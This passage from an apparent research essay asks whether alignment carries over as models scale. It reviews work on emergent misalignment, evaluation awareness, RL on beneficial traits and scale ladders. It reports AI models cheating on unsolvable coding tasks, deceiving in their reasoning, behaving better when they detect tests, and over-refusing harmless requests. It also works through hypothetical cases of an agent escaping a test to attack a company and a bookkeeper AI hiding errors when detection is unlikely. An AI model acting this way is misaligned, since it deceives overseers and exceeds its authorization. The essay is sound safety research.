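Even that result doesn't quite show capability generalizing further than alignment. Before the extra training, the Llama model scored zero on every test of competence in the new form, so its skills hadn't generalized to that form. The training then included many useful tasks but no harmful requests for the model to refuse. A fairer comparison would teach the new form with history questions alone, then test both maths and refusals. Still, developers often teach a model new skills without repeating all of its safety training, and these results suggest that the old safety training may not cover the new skills.

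The experiment also doesn't show what happened to the model's concept of harm. The concept may not have covered the new form, so the model no longer recognized the requests as harmful. Or the model may have recognized the harm and answered anyway, which would be a failure to use the concept and much closer to what Soares predicts. A linear probe could help distinguish these possibilities by testing whether the model's activations still represent harm when it reads a request in the new form.

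Li and colleagues' test of the Llama model on damaged text gives partial evidence on this question. As they deleted more of the text, the model's competence and its harmful answers both fell to nearly zero, so it seems to have needed some understanding of a request to answer it harmfully. But when they inserted noise instead, the model still gave harmful answers to 36% of the harmful requests after its scores on the other tests had fallen to zero.

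### Guessing what a person values

Suppose a patient always chooses doctors who take time to explain treatments, and they all happen to be family doctors. A good assistant would recommend another doctor who explains things well, whatever her specialty, while a worse one would just recommend more family doctors.

*Deep Value Benchmark* (Ashkinaze, Shen and colleagues, 2025) uses this kind of coincidence to test models. The test shows a model 5, 20 or 40 choices that a user has made between AI tools. For example, the user might always prefer a tool that avoids harm and uses formal language to one that promotes justice and uses informal language. The final question swaps the styles, so the user has to choose between avoiding harm in informal language and promoting justice in formal language. The score is the share of such questions on which the model predicts that the user will choose by value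 rather than style, and random guessing would score 0.5.

Nine models averaged 0.30, and all scored below 0.5. A model would get 0.30 if it followed the surface feature on 40% of the questions and guessed on the rest. Seeing more examples didn't help. Reasoning before answering lowered the average to 0.25, and explicitly telling the models to go by the deeper value raised it only to 0.33.

Larger models did slightly worse overall, but the smaller model scored higher in only three of five pairs from the same family. Llama 3 scored 0.37 at 8 billion parameters and 0.24 at 70 billion, whereas Gemini 2.0 Flash scored 0.40 and its smaller Lite version scored 0.34. The average difference within a pair was 0.07. This is decent evidence that size alone doesn't solve the problem, but only weak evidence that it makes the problem worse.

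A low score isn't necessarily a mistake, because the user's earlier choices fit both explanations equally well. Someone who has picked the formal tool 40 times may just like formal language. Ashkinaze and colleagues acknowledge that predicting the value isn't always reasonable, and that a perfect match between value and style is a worst case. The low score after an explicit instruction is harder to justify, because the model has been told to go by the value.

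The models could recognize the values well enough to match them to options with high accuracy when Ashkinaze and colleagues told the models which value each option expressed. They seem to have trouble working out which value explains someone's choices, and people may find this hard too. Human volunteers predicted 91% of choices in a similar task, but the researchers had told them which value the user held, so this isn't a human score for the main test.

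The benchmark is most relevant to the worry that a model will learn to please its raters instead of to be honest. If training worked like the benchmark's prompts, a model would often learn whatever surface feature accompanied good answers. But real training data is far more varied, and a surface feature will rarely match a value perfectly across all of it. The benchmark doesn't test what training does to a model, because the examples are all in the prompt, or the model's own values, because the model only predicts what someone else will choose.

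### Training on health and testing on code

An experiment at OpenAI gives the best evidence that good behaviour can spread. *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models* (Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues, 2026) used reinforcement learning, in which a model tries answers and training strengthens the ones that score well. The researchers had a language model write realistic conversations that test 15 traits, including truthfulness, fairness and openness to correction, in 12 fields such as medicine and law. Each conversation came with criteria for a good response.

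The researchers replaced 5% of a model's usual training data with these conversations and compared the resulting model with one that had the same amount of training on the usual data alone. The model trained with the conversations did better on 44 of 53 independently built tests, by 9 points on average. Thirty of these improvements were statistically significant, and three tests showed a significant decline.

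In a stricter experiment, all of the new conversations were about health. The model trained on them improved on 17 of 19 tests unrelated to health, and 14 of those improvements were significant. One of these tests consists of programming problems that can't be solved honestly, and the model's score for not cheating rose from 0.14 to 0.40. The model also deceived less in its written reasoning. Medical conversations have little in common with programming tasks on the surface, so the training must have changed something fairly general.

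Jagadeesh and colleagues tested several more mundane explanations. One was that the conversations themselves made the difference, so they trained another model on the same conversations but rewarded only general helpfulness. That model didn't improve significantly on any of ten representative tests, whereas the model rewarded for the beneficial traits improved on seven.

The model also refused more often on the alignment tests, in 24% of cases compared with 13% for the ordinary model. But it did better on 19 of 20 tests even when the researchers counted only questions that neither model had refused.

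A model might also have learned to behave well only when it recognizes a test. To check this, Jagadeesh and colleagues looked at 16 tests built from real user conversations. The model improved on 14 of them, and the average gain across all 16 was 3.6 points. The average gain on the other 37 tests must have been about 11.5 points. The gain may be smaller on the tests built from real conversations because the model behaves better when a prompt looks like a test, or because those conversations left less room for improvement.

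These results directly support the claim that developers can change how a model uses its value concepts across many fields at once. But they don't show that alignment generalizes further than capability, because capability also improved, by about 5 points on graduate-level science questions and 7 on software engineering. They also concern transfer between subjects in models of roughly the same capability, whereas the sharp left turn is about what happens when capability increases.

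Critics can also cite the results for individual traits. Recent models score better overall than older ones on the same kinds of conversations, but openness to correction remains one of their weaker traits. Yudkowsky would expect this, since he thinks competence works against openness to correction. A simpler explanation is that developers have put less effort into training this trait or that the test for it is harder.

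### Stories about well-behaved AI

Developers can also try to influence a model through the text about AI in its training data. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch. About 1% of one model's training text was invented articles, stories and lectures about AI systems that behave well when the stakes are high. The researchers gave each model short scenarios and asked it to choose between a good action and a bad one, such as one that would help it gain resources or avoid shutdown.

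| Text the model learned from | Bad choices, scenarios with matching documents | Bad choices, other scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Web text without most discussion of AI | 31% | 22% |
| Web text plus documents about badly behaved AI | 51% | 40% |
| Web text plus documents about well-behaved AI | 9% | 6% |

The fall from 45% to 9% came on scenarios that also appeared in the invented documents, so the model might just have remembered how similar stories ended. The fall from 40% to 6% is better evidence of transfer because the researchers hadn't written documents for those scenarios. The advantage also persisted after post-training. When a prompt asked the post-trained models to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model that had read about well-behaved AI made bad choices 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the one trained on ordinary text.

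The test still closely resembles the training material. A model that has read thousands of stories about AI systems resisting temptation can probably tell which of two options belongs in such a story. Choosing that option in a quiz is also much easier than behaving well during a long task. Tice and colleagues acknowledge that their models are too weak for more realistic tests.

OpenAI tried the same documents on a stronger model, similar in size to its o4-mini, during midtraining, a stage between pretraining and post-training. The results were mostly negative. One version of the model was trained on documents about well-behaved AI, another on documents about badly behaved AI, and a third on neither. All three then got the same reasoning training and no safety training.

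The three versions ranked in the expected order on the quiz that Tice and colleagues had used, though the gaps were smaller. On most of the more realistic chat tests, it made little difference whether a model had read about good or bad AI, and on one, the version that had read about bad AI behaved better. In tests where the model carried out tasks by itself as an agent, the three versions' average scores did not differ significantly.

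On the chat tests, the versions trained on either kind of document did at least as well as the one trained on neither. OpenAI suggests that any discussion of alignment may make the subject more prominent for the model, whether the AI in the story behaves well or badly. If so, the documents helped the model recognize when alignment was at issue but didn't give it a lasting preference for good or bad behavior.

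The documents may have transferred less well than the health training because reading about good behaviour mainly teaches a model what a good AI would do, while rewarding the model's own answers changes its behaviour more directly. This would fit the distinction between encoding and use, but the two experiments also differ in other ways. In particular, the documents came before a long stretch of reinforcement learning that could have erased their effect, whereas the health conversations were part of that training.

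### Emergent misalignment

Tice and colleagues found that their documents didn't protect a model against emergent misalignment, an effect Betley and colleagues reported in 2025. Betley's team trained models to write insecure code, and the models then misbehaved in conversations unrelated to code, even declaring themselves to be Nazis.

Optimists and pessimists both cite this result in support of their views. If learning to write insecure code makes a model cruel, the model presumably represents the two as related, perhaps as parts of a general concept of badness. An optimist can hope that training a few good behaviours will also produce many others, and the health experiment looks like the same effect in reverse. A pessimist will point out that a small amount of narrow training undid much of the model's alignment, and conclude that the alignment can't have been very deep.

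In 2025, Soligo and colleagues proposed that the effect depends on a shared direction in models' activations. They compared models that had become misaligned through training on different kinds of bad data and found very similar misalignment directions, with cosine similarities mostly above 0.8. If a single direction covered every kind of misalignment, developers would have an obvious thing to monitor.

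Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, found that the similarity depends heavily on the format of the training data.

| Training data of the two models | Model family | Average cosine between misalignment directions |
|---|---|---|
| Bad medical advice; unpopular artistic tastes | Qwen | 0.80 |
| Bad medical advice; risky financial advice | Olmo | 0.77 |
| Bad medical advice; bad medical advice rewritten as code | Qwen | 0.46 |
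| Bad medical advice; insecure code | Olmo | −0.04 |

The researchers then tried to use a direction from one model to repair another. An Olmo model trained on bad medical advice gave misaligned answers 4.5% of the time. Removing its own misalignment direction reduced this to 1.3%, but removing the direction found in a model trained on insecure code raised it to 15.3%. This is one model and one repair, and it would help to know what removing a random direction does. Still, the result is a clear warning against finding a misalignment direction in one kind of data and relying on it everywhere.

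The format also changes how far the misbehaviour spreads. When the researchers rewrote advice as code, or code as advice, without changing the content, the rate of misaligned answers fell by about half on average. They could also partly predict which questions would bring out the misbehaviour. The closer a question's activations in the original model were to those for the training data, the worse the trained model behaved. The correlation between distance and misbehaviour averaged −0.73 across 12 combinations of model and data. This figure somewhat overstates how well the method predicts misbehaviour, because it comes from averages over groups of up to 20 questions, at the layer where the correlation was strongest.

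In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) also found that a model's activations from before the narrow training could predict how well aligned its answers would be afterwards. So the misbehaviour doesn't seem to spread evenly to everything a model does. Mingxuan Li and colleagues think this counts against the popular idea that the model switches to an evil character. When they instructed models to be evil, they found no consistent relation between the misbehaviour and a question's distance from the training data.

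If bad behaviour fades with distance from the training data, a flaw in one part of training may do less damage than people feared. But good behaviour might fade in the same way, which would be a problem for systems that keep encountering new situations. In the health experiment, the improvement reached programming tasks, which suggests that good behaviour doesn't always fade quickly. The two results may be compatible, because Jagadeesh and colleagues used reinforcement learning, whereas Mingxuan Li and colleagues only trained models to imitate example answers.

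Neither the misalignment nor its repair looks like a deep or lasting change in values. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reports that a few good examples seemed to cure a misaligned model almost immediately, but most of that apparent cure came from a difference in answer length. Once the researchers had evened out the lengths, they could make the same model misaligned and aligned again in repeated cycles.

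### Is there a "goodness" direction?

In *What about the experimental result suggesting good behaviors correlate?*, on their book's website, Yudkowsky and Soares call emergent misalignment a minor positive sign because it suggests that developers can get weak systems to behave well in many ways at once. Before AI becomes dangerous, these systems may therefore be more useful than Yudkowsky and Soares had expected. But they doubt that this helps much with superintelligence.

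One reason is that a model's internal direction for "goodness" probably doesn't match goodness exactly. It might, for example, give too much weight to social consensus and too little to uncomfortable truths. They mention that Llama 2 refused on ethical grounds to explain how to gut a fish. They doubt that we would like the result if a superintelligence pushed the world as far as it could in that direction.

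The evidence supports this doubt, and makes it unclear whether there is a single direction at all. Jagadeesh and colleagues compared the scores of OpenAI models from o3 to GPT-5.5 on many alignment tests. If one underlying trait drove all the scores, a model that did well on one test would usually do well on the others. Good behaviours did go together, but only loosely. The average correlation between tests was 0.11, which is more than chance would produce, and the strongest common factor explained 28% of the variation, compared with 15 to 21% by chance.

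Carlsmith argues that an imperfect direction matters less if a system only has to refuse certain actions and doesn't try to maximize goodness. The fish example is also about an old model. But newer methods may also produce some excess caution, since the training in beneficial traits raised refusals in everyday conversations from 1.5% to 2.7%.

Their other reason is that a model can have a concept of goodness without being driven by it. They see current models as able to put on different masks, and think the important question is what determines which mask a model wears. They note that ChatGPT says people shouldn't encourage someone who is psychotic, but then encourages psychotic people itself.

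We can partly test this on current models. If good behaviour is only a mask, a prompt to play another character should remove it about equally easily, however developers trained the model. Jagadeesh and colleagues told an ordinary model and one trained in beneficial traits to play a bad medical adviser. The ordinary model's average score on five health tests fell from 0.395 to 0.144, a loss of 64%, while the other model's fell from 0.455 to 0.336, a loss of 26%. Both responded about equally to a prompt asking for careful medical advice, so the second model hadn't just become worse at following instructions.

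Training can therefore make a good role harder to displace, which is some evidence against the idea that all of a model's roles are equally shallow. After further training on bad medical advice, the same model's score on general questions about alignment fell by only 0.07, compared with 0.46 for another model. But the other model hadn't had any reinforcement learning, so we can't attribute the difference to training in beneficial traits.

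Yudkowsky and Soares could accept all of this and still ask whether a much smarter system would keep playing its roles. A prompt that tells a model to give bad advice puts only fairly crude pressure on it. They worry more about a system that finds its own reasons to abandon a role.

### If an agent exceeds its instructions

Most of these experiments use short conversations, but an agent working on its own could fail more seriously. For example, a developer might test an agent's hacking skills in a closed environment, and the agent might break out and attack a real company to learn how the test is scored.

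Such an attack would show capability without reliable restraint, as the critics predict, but its cause inside the model would still be unclear. The agent might have misapplied the concept of authorization by treating the company as part of the test. Or it might have understood that the attack was unauthorized and gone ahead anyway to score well. Developers would need different remedies for these two failures.

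### From current models to superhuman ones

Jan Leike, who has led alignment teams at OpenAI and Anthropic, has argued since 2022 that people could start with a system about as good at alignment research as they are, and aligned well enough for them to use and check its work. That system would then help them align a more capable one, so they wouldn't need to work out how to align a superhuman system by themselves. Under this plan, alignment has to carry over at every step, but never across a huge leap in capability.

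Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher at Anthropic, is more cautious about what we can learn from current models. In November 2025 he wrote that he considered the models of the time fairly well aligned, but that alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem. He thinks developers have mostly not yet faced the hardest parts, because people can still read what a model does and judge whether it is good. He expects more trouble once systems are smarter than their overseers, and once developers train them heavily on long tasks where gaining power is useful.

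The health experiment depended on the kind of oversight that Hubinger expects to become difficult. Jagadeesh and colleagues could reward good behaviour because people could state what a good answer to a medical question looks like. If no one can do that for a superhuman system's plans, Leike's approach has to rely on earlier AI systems to help judge them, and those systems will be useful judges only if their own alignment has carried over.

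## Could a ladder of model sizes reveal the change in time?

Leike's plan depends on people noticing when alignment fails to carry over from one system to the next. A ladder of model sizes looks like a good tool for this. Researchers would test how each model uses a concept such as harm, hoping to see any change begin while the models are still too weak to do much damage.

This works only if four things are true:

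- The change begins somewhere within the range of sizes on the ladder.
- The test measures use and not just encoding.
- The test includes cases where the old use and the new one give different answers.
- The models differ in little except scale.

The choice of test cases matters. The bookkeeping AI that came to see honesty as a means to good outcomes will look perfectly honest at every size if honesty leads to good outcomes in every test case.

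### What today's studies cover

None of the studies in this table meets all four conditions.

| Study | Sizes within one family | Measure of use | Cases where old and new uses would differ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yu and colleagues | Llama 3.1 at 8 and 70 billion parameters; Qwen2.5 at 7, 14 and 32 billion | Questionnaire answers under steering | No |
| *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge* | OLMo-2 at 1 and 7 billion | Some steering, without a random direction for comparison | Dilemmas, but no verdicts on them |
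| Huang and colleagues | Qwen at half a billion and 7 billion | Answers under steering | No |
| Lampinen and colleagues | Gemma 3 at 4, 12 and 27 billion | The largest model's own answers | Yes, but almost all about truth |

The models here range from 7 to 70 billion parameters, a single tenfold step, and the largest is Llama 3.1 70B. Developers of the leading systems of 2026 usually don't publish parameter counts, so outsiders can't say exactly how much larger those systems are. The developers also keep the parameters themselves private, so outside researchers can question the systems but can't probe or steer them. The gap in capability is certainly wide, though, because Llama 3.1 dates from 2024.

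Saved versions of a single model make a longer ladder. OLMo-2 1B had processed about 2 billion tokens at step 1,000 and 2.2 trillion by the end, a roughly thousandfold increase in training compute. But even the final version has only about a billion parameters.

Even within one family, something other than size can cause a difference. In the smaller Llama 3.1 model, post-training increased the separation between posts about care and baseline posts by 0.35 standard deviations. In the larger one, it changed no category by more than 0.14. Comparing only the post-trained versions would therefore mix up the effect of size with the effect of post-training. Probes for all six moral categories also tolerated about 2.3 times less noise in OLMoE, which routes text through sub-networks, than in the ordinary OLMo-2 1B. The paper attributes this gap to the scale of the activations rather than to more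 fragile moral concepts in OLMoE.

### A trend that broke down

Researchers have already tried to extrapolate one internal representation from small models to large ones: evaluation awareness, a model's ability to tell a test from ordinary use. *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models* (2025) probed 15 models with 0.27 to 70 billion parameters and reported that the probes worked better on larger models, following a power law. The paper says this makes it possible to forecast deceptive behaviour in future models. It excluded the Qwen models from the main analysis because their results looked anomalous, possibly from exposure to the test data in training.

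*Representational Depth of Evaluation Awareness Shifts With Scale in Open-Weight Language Models* (Manek, 2026) tested 11 models, including six sizes of Qwen2.5, and found no sign that the Qwen models had memorized the test. The probe score in this table is the chance that the probe correctly ranks a test item against an ordinary item, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. The last column gives each model's accuracy when asked directly whether an item was a test item or an ordinary one.

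| Model | Probe score | Depth of the best layer | Accuracy when asked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 0.71 | 33% | 56% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 0.79 | 96% | 49% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 0.79 | 97% | 48% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.69 | 56% | 59% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 0.75 | 2% | 62% |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 0.73 | 3% | 59% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.76 | 89% | 77% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.66 | 98% | 61% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 0.59 | 30% | 51% |

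Qwen's score rises from the 0.5 to the 3 billion parameter model and falls from the 3 to the 7 billion one, so a researcher with only two of these models could report either trend, depending on which two they had. Some of this change may be noise, because with 200 items of each kind, every score has a standard error of about 0.03. The decline in Gemma is much too large to be explained by noise.

The best layer also moves from the end of the network to the beginning as the Qwen models grow. A researcher who probed the same late layer at every size might therefore record a decline even though the model still encoded the distinction elsewhere. Moral concepts may pose the same problem. Yu and colleagues found the internal features that best match their moral directions mostly in the middle layers of the Llama models, at both ends of Qwen2.5 7B, and in the final layers of a 30-billion-parameter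 Qwen3 model.

The probe works best in the Qwen models with 1.5 and 3 billion parameters, but those models do no better than chance when asked. Probe scores across model sizes therefore can't replace measurements of behaviour, and the relation between the two differs between Qwen and Gemma.

Evaluation awareness could also spoil the behavioural tests. If larger models recognize tests more often and behave better when they do, the results will look most reassuring for the largest models. Manek found no such steady increase with model size, but the largest model in that study has 32 billion parameters.

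### How much a clean result is worth

Suppose we think there is a 50% chance that the use of some value concept will shift over the next five tenfold increases in scale, and that the shift is equally likely to come in each. Each step then has a 10% chance of being where the shift comes, and there is a 50% chance of no shift. Suppose also that we test a ladder of models covering the first two steps, using tests that would catch any shift there, and find none.

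This eliminates 20 of the 100 points. Of the 80 that remain, 30 belong to a shift in the later steps, so the total chance of a shift has fallen from 50% to 30/80, or 37.5%. But the chance of a shift *still to come* has risen from 30% to 37.5%, because an early shift has been ruled out.

If the tests would catch only half of all shifts, 10 points for a missed shift remain, along with the 30 for a later one. The probability of a shift is then 40/90, or 44.4%, made up of a 33.3% chance that it is still ahead and an 11.1% chance that it has already happened and the tests missed it. The table shows the results for other ladders.

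| Tenfold steps covered | Share of shifts the tests would catch | Shift still ahead | Shift already missed | Total chance of a shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | All | 44.4% | 0% | 44.4% |
| 2 | All | 37.5% | 0% | 37.5% |
| 2 | Half | 33.3% | 11.1% | 44.4% |
| 2 | None | 30% | 20% | 50% |
| 4 | All | 16.7% | 0% | 16.7% |
| 4 | Half | 12.5% | 25% | 37.5% |

A test that detects only encoding can't catch shifts in use, so the total risk stays at 50% no matter how often the test finds no shift. Doubling the length of the ladder has the same effect on the total risk as doubling the share of shifts the tests catch, but the remaining risks differ. With a long ladder and weak tests, most of the remaining risk is that a shift has already happened in models people are using.

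The 50% and the assumption that every step is equally risky are only illustrations. Yudkowsky expects the most important test to come when a system is able to overpower its creators, which would put nearly all of the risk in the later steps. If the first two steps account for only 5 of the 50 percentage points, a perfect ladder with clean results lowers the total from 50% to 47.4%. So people who expect a late change have little reason, given that belief, to be reassured by clean results from small models.

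An alarm needs interpretation too. Suppose there is a 20% chance that a shift has happened, and the tests catch every shift within the two steps but also sound an alarm in one of every five cases where nothing has changed. After an alarm, the chance that a shift has happened is 56%. If the tests catch only half of the shifts, it is 38%. Current measures often disagree with each other, so a false alarm rate of one in five may be optimistic.

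### Would the change come gradually?

A ladder is most useful if the change starts small and grows, since researchers could then extrapolate from a faint trend. But a steady trend can be invisible in a model's choices, as the bookkeeper example shows. If silence earns the clinic £10,000 and discovery would cost it £200,000, the clinic comes out ahead on average by staying silent once the chance of discovery drops below 5%. Suppose the AI gets better at hiding things with each tenfold increase in scale, so that this chance falls from 10% to 8%, 6.4%, 5.1% and then 4.1%. The AI reports the error at the first four sizes and hides it at the fifth.

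Researchers who used a two-step ladder and recorded only the AI's choices would find no change. If they also recorded its estimate of the chance of discovery, they would see that estimate fall by a fifth at each step and could predict roughly where it would cross 5%. But they would have to know in advance to record it.

Researchers have had a similar argument about capabilities. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) called an ability emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones don't, so nobody could predict it by extrapolating from the smaller models alone. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) recounts one of their examples, arithmetic with remainders. Models seemed unable to do it until their training exceeded about 10²² operations, and then accuracy suddenly began to rise. By the usual estimate of six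 operations per parameter per token, training OLMo-2 1B took about twice as many.

In 2023, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo replied that such jumps may come from how researchers score models. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) summarizes their point that all-or-nothing scores like exact-match accuracy jump sharply while the underlying probabilities improve smoothly. Suppose a model has to produce a ten-digit answer. If it gets each digit right 60% of the time, it gets the whole answer right 0.6% of the time. At 80% per digit the figure is 11%, and at 95% it is 60%.

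Smoother scores make forecasting easier, but people who depend on the outcomes still face a sudden change. If an agent makes 100 decisions in which it could deceive someone, and has a 99.9% chance of being honest in each, it completes the whole task honestly about 90% of the time. If that chance drops to 99%, it does so only about 37% of the time. Researchers who want early warning should record each decision as well as the outcome of the task.

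Some jumps remain even with a better score, however. Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, trained small models hundreds of times from different random starting points. One task was to add numbers longer than any in the training data. At many sizes, the runs split into a cluster that succeeded and a cluster that failed, and the two clusters remained when the researchers used a continuous measure of error. The share of successful runs grew gradually with size, but a plot of one run per size could show either a jump or a smooth rise, depending on luck.

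They found something similar in a real language model. They reset part of Qwen2.5 0.5B and retrained it 80 times on a mixture of news and multiple-choice questions, and the scores again formed two clusters. Some of the retrained models scored close to zero because they never relearned the answer format, while others scored at least as well as guessing. Qwen2.5 1.5B relearned the format every time.

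If shifts in values work like this, one model per size isn't enough. Suppose that at some size 30% of training runs would produce a model that uses honesty only as a means. A single run has a 70% chance of missing this, three runs have a 34% chance, and ten have a 3% chance. Developers of the largest systems can't afford ten runs. But the randomness helps anyone who has many small models, because a few runs will show a change at sizes where most still don't. In the addition task, the first successes appeared at smaller sizes than the one where the typical run jumped.

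Abrupt changes can also have an identifiable cause inside the model. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (Baherwani, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studied ten training runs at each of five model sizes, from 14 to 410 million parameters. The main task was to continue a repeated sequence. All of the larger models learned it, but some of the smaller ones never did, and the timing varied between runs. The jump in ability coincided with certain attention heads learning which parts of the text to attend to. When the researchers copied the attention patterns of 16 such heads into the version of the model saved just before the jump, that version gained most of the ability.

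Average training error gives little warning of such jumps. Hong and Hong (2025), in *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models*, report that a tiny model trained on Shakespeare went from producing fragments to producing whole words, and that the usual error curves didn't show the change. This result is weak evidence about large models, but it agrees with the findings from larger ones. All of these studies concern capabilities, and a change in how a model uses its values might be smoother or more abrupt.

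### Forecasting a jump during training

If the cause of a jump forms before the jump, developers can watch for it during training. *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* (Howe, 2026) tests this on the same kind of ability, noticing that a sequence has occurred before and copying what came next. To do this, a model first needs an attention head that attends to the previous token.

Howe trained 30 small models with identical settings but different random starting points. They acquired the ability between steps 5,650 and 7,400. When the earlier head formed predicted the order almost perfectly, with a median warning of 975 steps, or about 15% of the run. Training error predicted the order equally well but with only 50 steps of warning, which is closer to detecting the jump than forecasting it.

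Howe then tested the rule on new models without changing it. The ability appeared within the predicted 300-step window in all 10 wider models and in 9 of 10 models trained on a different artificial language. The rule gave no false alarms in models that couldn't acquire the ability because their data contained no repetition or because they had too few layers.

In another artificial language, the previous token was useful for other reasons, so the earlier head formed even in all ten models that could never acquire the ability, and the rule gave a false alarm for each one. Howe fixed this by also requiring a slight improvement in the model's behaviour before raising an alarm. The combined rule gave no false alarms and predicted the order perfectly in the ten models that did acquire the ability.

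The time between the alarm and the jump also depended on the learning rate, and more than doubled when the rate was halved. The ratio between their steps was more stable, with the jump coming at about 1.19 times the step of the alarm. If this ratio held for a large system, which nobody has shown, an ability due to appear on day 60 of training would trigger an alarm around day 50.

Howe says that most of the capabilities people worry about in frontier models have no known precursor. Developers train only one model at the largest size and have no matching models that lack the ability, so they can't measure false alarms. They also change their training methods, which can make a forecaster fail. In a separate experiment, the forecaster that best avoided false alarms stopped working when Howe altered the training. The main results cover only one ability in two-layer models. Howe recorded the predictions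 in a public code repository rather than with an independent body.

The hardest part of predicting a shift in values is finding a precursor. For the bookkeeper, one candidate is its ability to judge whether the manager will discover an omission. But an honest bookkeeper also needs that ability, for example to work out where other people's errors are likely to go unnoticed. An alarm based on it alone would probably fail the way Howe's simple rule did in the language where the previous token had other uses. A better alarm might also require a small change in behaviour, such as vaguer error reports when a report could lead to suspension. Developers could measure false alarms by training similar models in settings where honest reporting never has bad consequences for the model.

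### Changes that don't come from size

Even a ladder that reached frontier models could miss a shift caused by something other than size. Training, for example, can change a model without making it bigger. In Yu and colleagues' experiments, post-training made Mistral-7B about 20 times as responsive to steering along moral directions. Reinforcement learning on health conversations made one of OpenAI's models cheat less at programming.

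Tools can change what a model does without any training. If the clinic lets the bookkeeper edit its own activity log, the chance of discovery might immediately fall from 10% to 2%, and the AI would start hiding harmless errors. A long conversation can have a similar effect, as the experiment on chakras showed for truth. A system that keeps learning after release may, a month later, differ from the version that passed the tests. If Byrnes is right about autonomous learning, the number of unsupervised rounds of learning matters more than model size.

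If half of the 50% in the earlier example comes from shifts that size alone wouldn't cause, a perfect ladder over two steps lowers the total only to 44.4%.

Some shifts may need two causes at once. The factuality direction in Gemma reversed in long conversations at 12 and 27 billion parameters but hardly at all at 4 billion. A researcher would have missed the reversal by testing several model sizes only on short prompts, or several conversation lengths only on the smallest model.

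Testing every combination of factors soon requires training many models. Five sizes, four amounts of reinforcement learning, three context lengths, and tools present or absent make 120 combinations. Only size and reinforcement learning require separate training, so the full test needs 20 models, or 200 if each is trained ten times. A smaller first test could use only the lowest and highest setting of each factor, which takes 16 combinations and four kinds of model. It would miss a shift that appears only at intermediate settings, but would catch many that occur only when two factors are combined.

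### A test with invented facts

Researchers can revise a model's picture of the world themselves instead of waiting for a large model to do so. They can make the same revision at every model size and then see what happens to a value concept.

Suppose researchers invent a moss that grows on damp walls. Every model in the series first learns from made-up articles that people scrape the moss off before repainting. One copy of each model then reads that the moss is a single animal, not a mass of small plants, and that scraping it causes it pain except in winter, when it is dormant. Another copy reads that the moss is a single plant that conducts electricity. Both copies have to revise what kind of thing the moss is, but only the first has a reason to extend its concept of harm.

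Before any training, a group of people agrees on the right verdicts, for example that scraping the moss in summer to save a little paint is harmful and scraping it in winter isn't. If they can't agree on a case, the researchers keep it separate and check whether the model asks for guidance.

The researchers then take three measurements on cases that are not in the articles. They check whether a linear probe trained on ordinary harm also responds to summer scraping. They remove the harm direction from the model's activations and check whether this changes its decisions more than removing a random direction does. And, without mentioning ethics, they have the model plan the upkeep of a building where scraping is the cheapest option.

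| Probe responds to summer scraping | Removing the harm direction changes the plan | Model avoids summer scraping | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Yes | The concept covers the new case and guides the choice |
| Yes | No | No | The model recognizes the harm but doesn't act on it |
| No | No | No | The concept doesn't cover the new case |
| Yes | No | Yes | Something else guides the choice, such as a guess about what people will approve of |
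| No | No | Yes | The probe missed the concept, or the model has another reason |

If the second row became more common in larger models, this would be evidence for Soares's view. If the third row became more common, the problem would lie in how the concept extends to a changed world. A ladder that measured only choices couldn't distinguish between these two cases.

Published studies already provide several of the methods needed. Reblitz-Richardson trained copies of one early model on different texts and compared their moral probes. Li, Sovrano and colleagues taught models a new form of text and tested whether their refusals carried over to it. The Deep Value Benchmark separated a value from a surface feature that had always accompanied it. Yu and colleagues measured causal effects at several sizes. Zhao and colleagues reset part of a finished model and retrained it, a method that would give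 many runs at each size without training each one from scratch.

The researchers would also have to check that the models had learned the facts equally well. A small model that cannot recall what the moss is will scrape it for that reason alone, which would look like an effect of size. They could ask factual questions first and compare only models that answer them about equally well. To detect a fall in good choices from 90% to 80% between two sizes, they would need roughly 200 cases at each size, and more if repeated runs gave different results.

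Researchers should also report easy and hard cases separately. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, warns that opposite trends on tasks of different difficulty can combine to look like no progress. If larger models got better at obvious cases of harm to the moss and worse at subtle ones, the average might stay flat.

If a method that needs no labels could find the model's own standard of right and wrong, people wouldn't have to set the verdicts themselves. Lampinen and colleagues tried such a method for truth. It looks for a direction along which "yes" and "no" consistently receive opposite values. After a long conversation, it usually did worse than chance on questions about the conversation's topic, and it wasn't always reliable on general questions either.

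A model that is told the moss feels pain has an easier task than a system that has to discover something like this by itself. Researchers could get closer to the harder case by giving a third copy of each model articles that leave out the conclusion and report only the observations, for instance that the moss shrinks from a blade and later avoids the places where someone scraped it. Perhaps only the larger models would work out that the moss is an animal. The researchers could then check whether those models stop scraping it in summer, as the copies that read the conclusion should.
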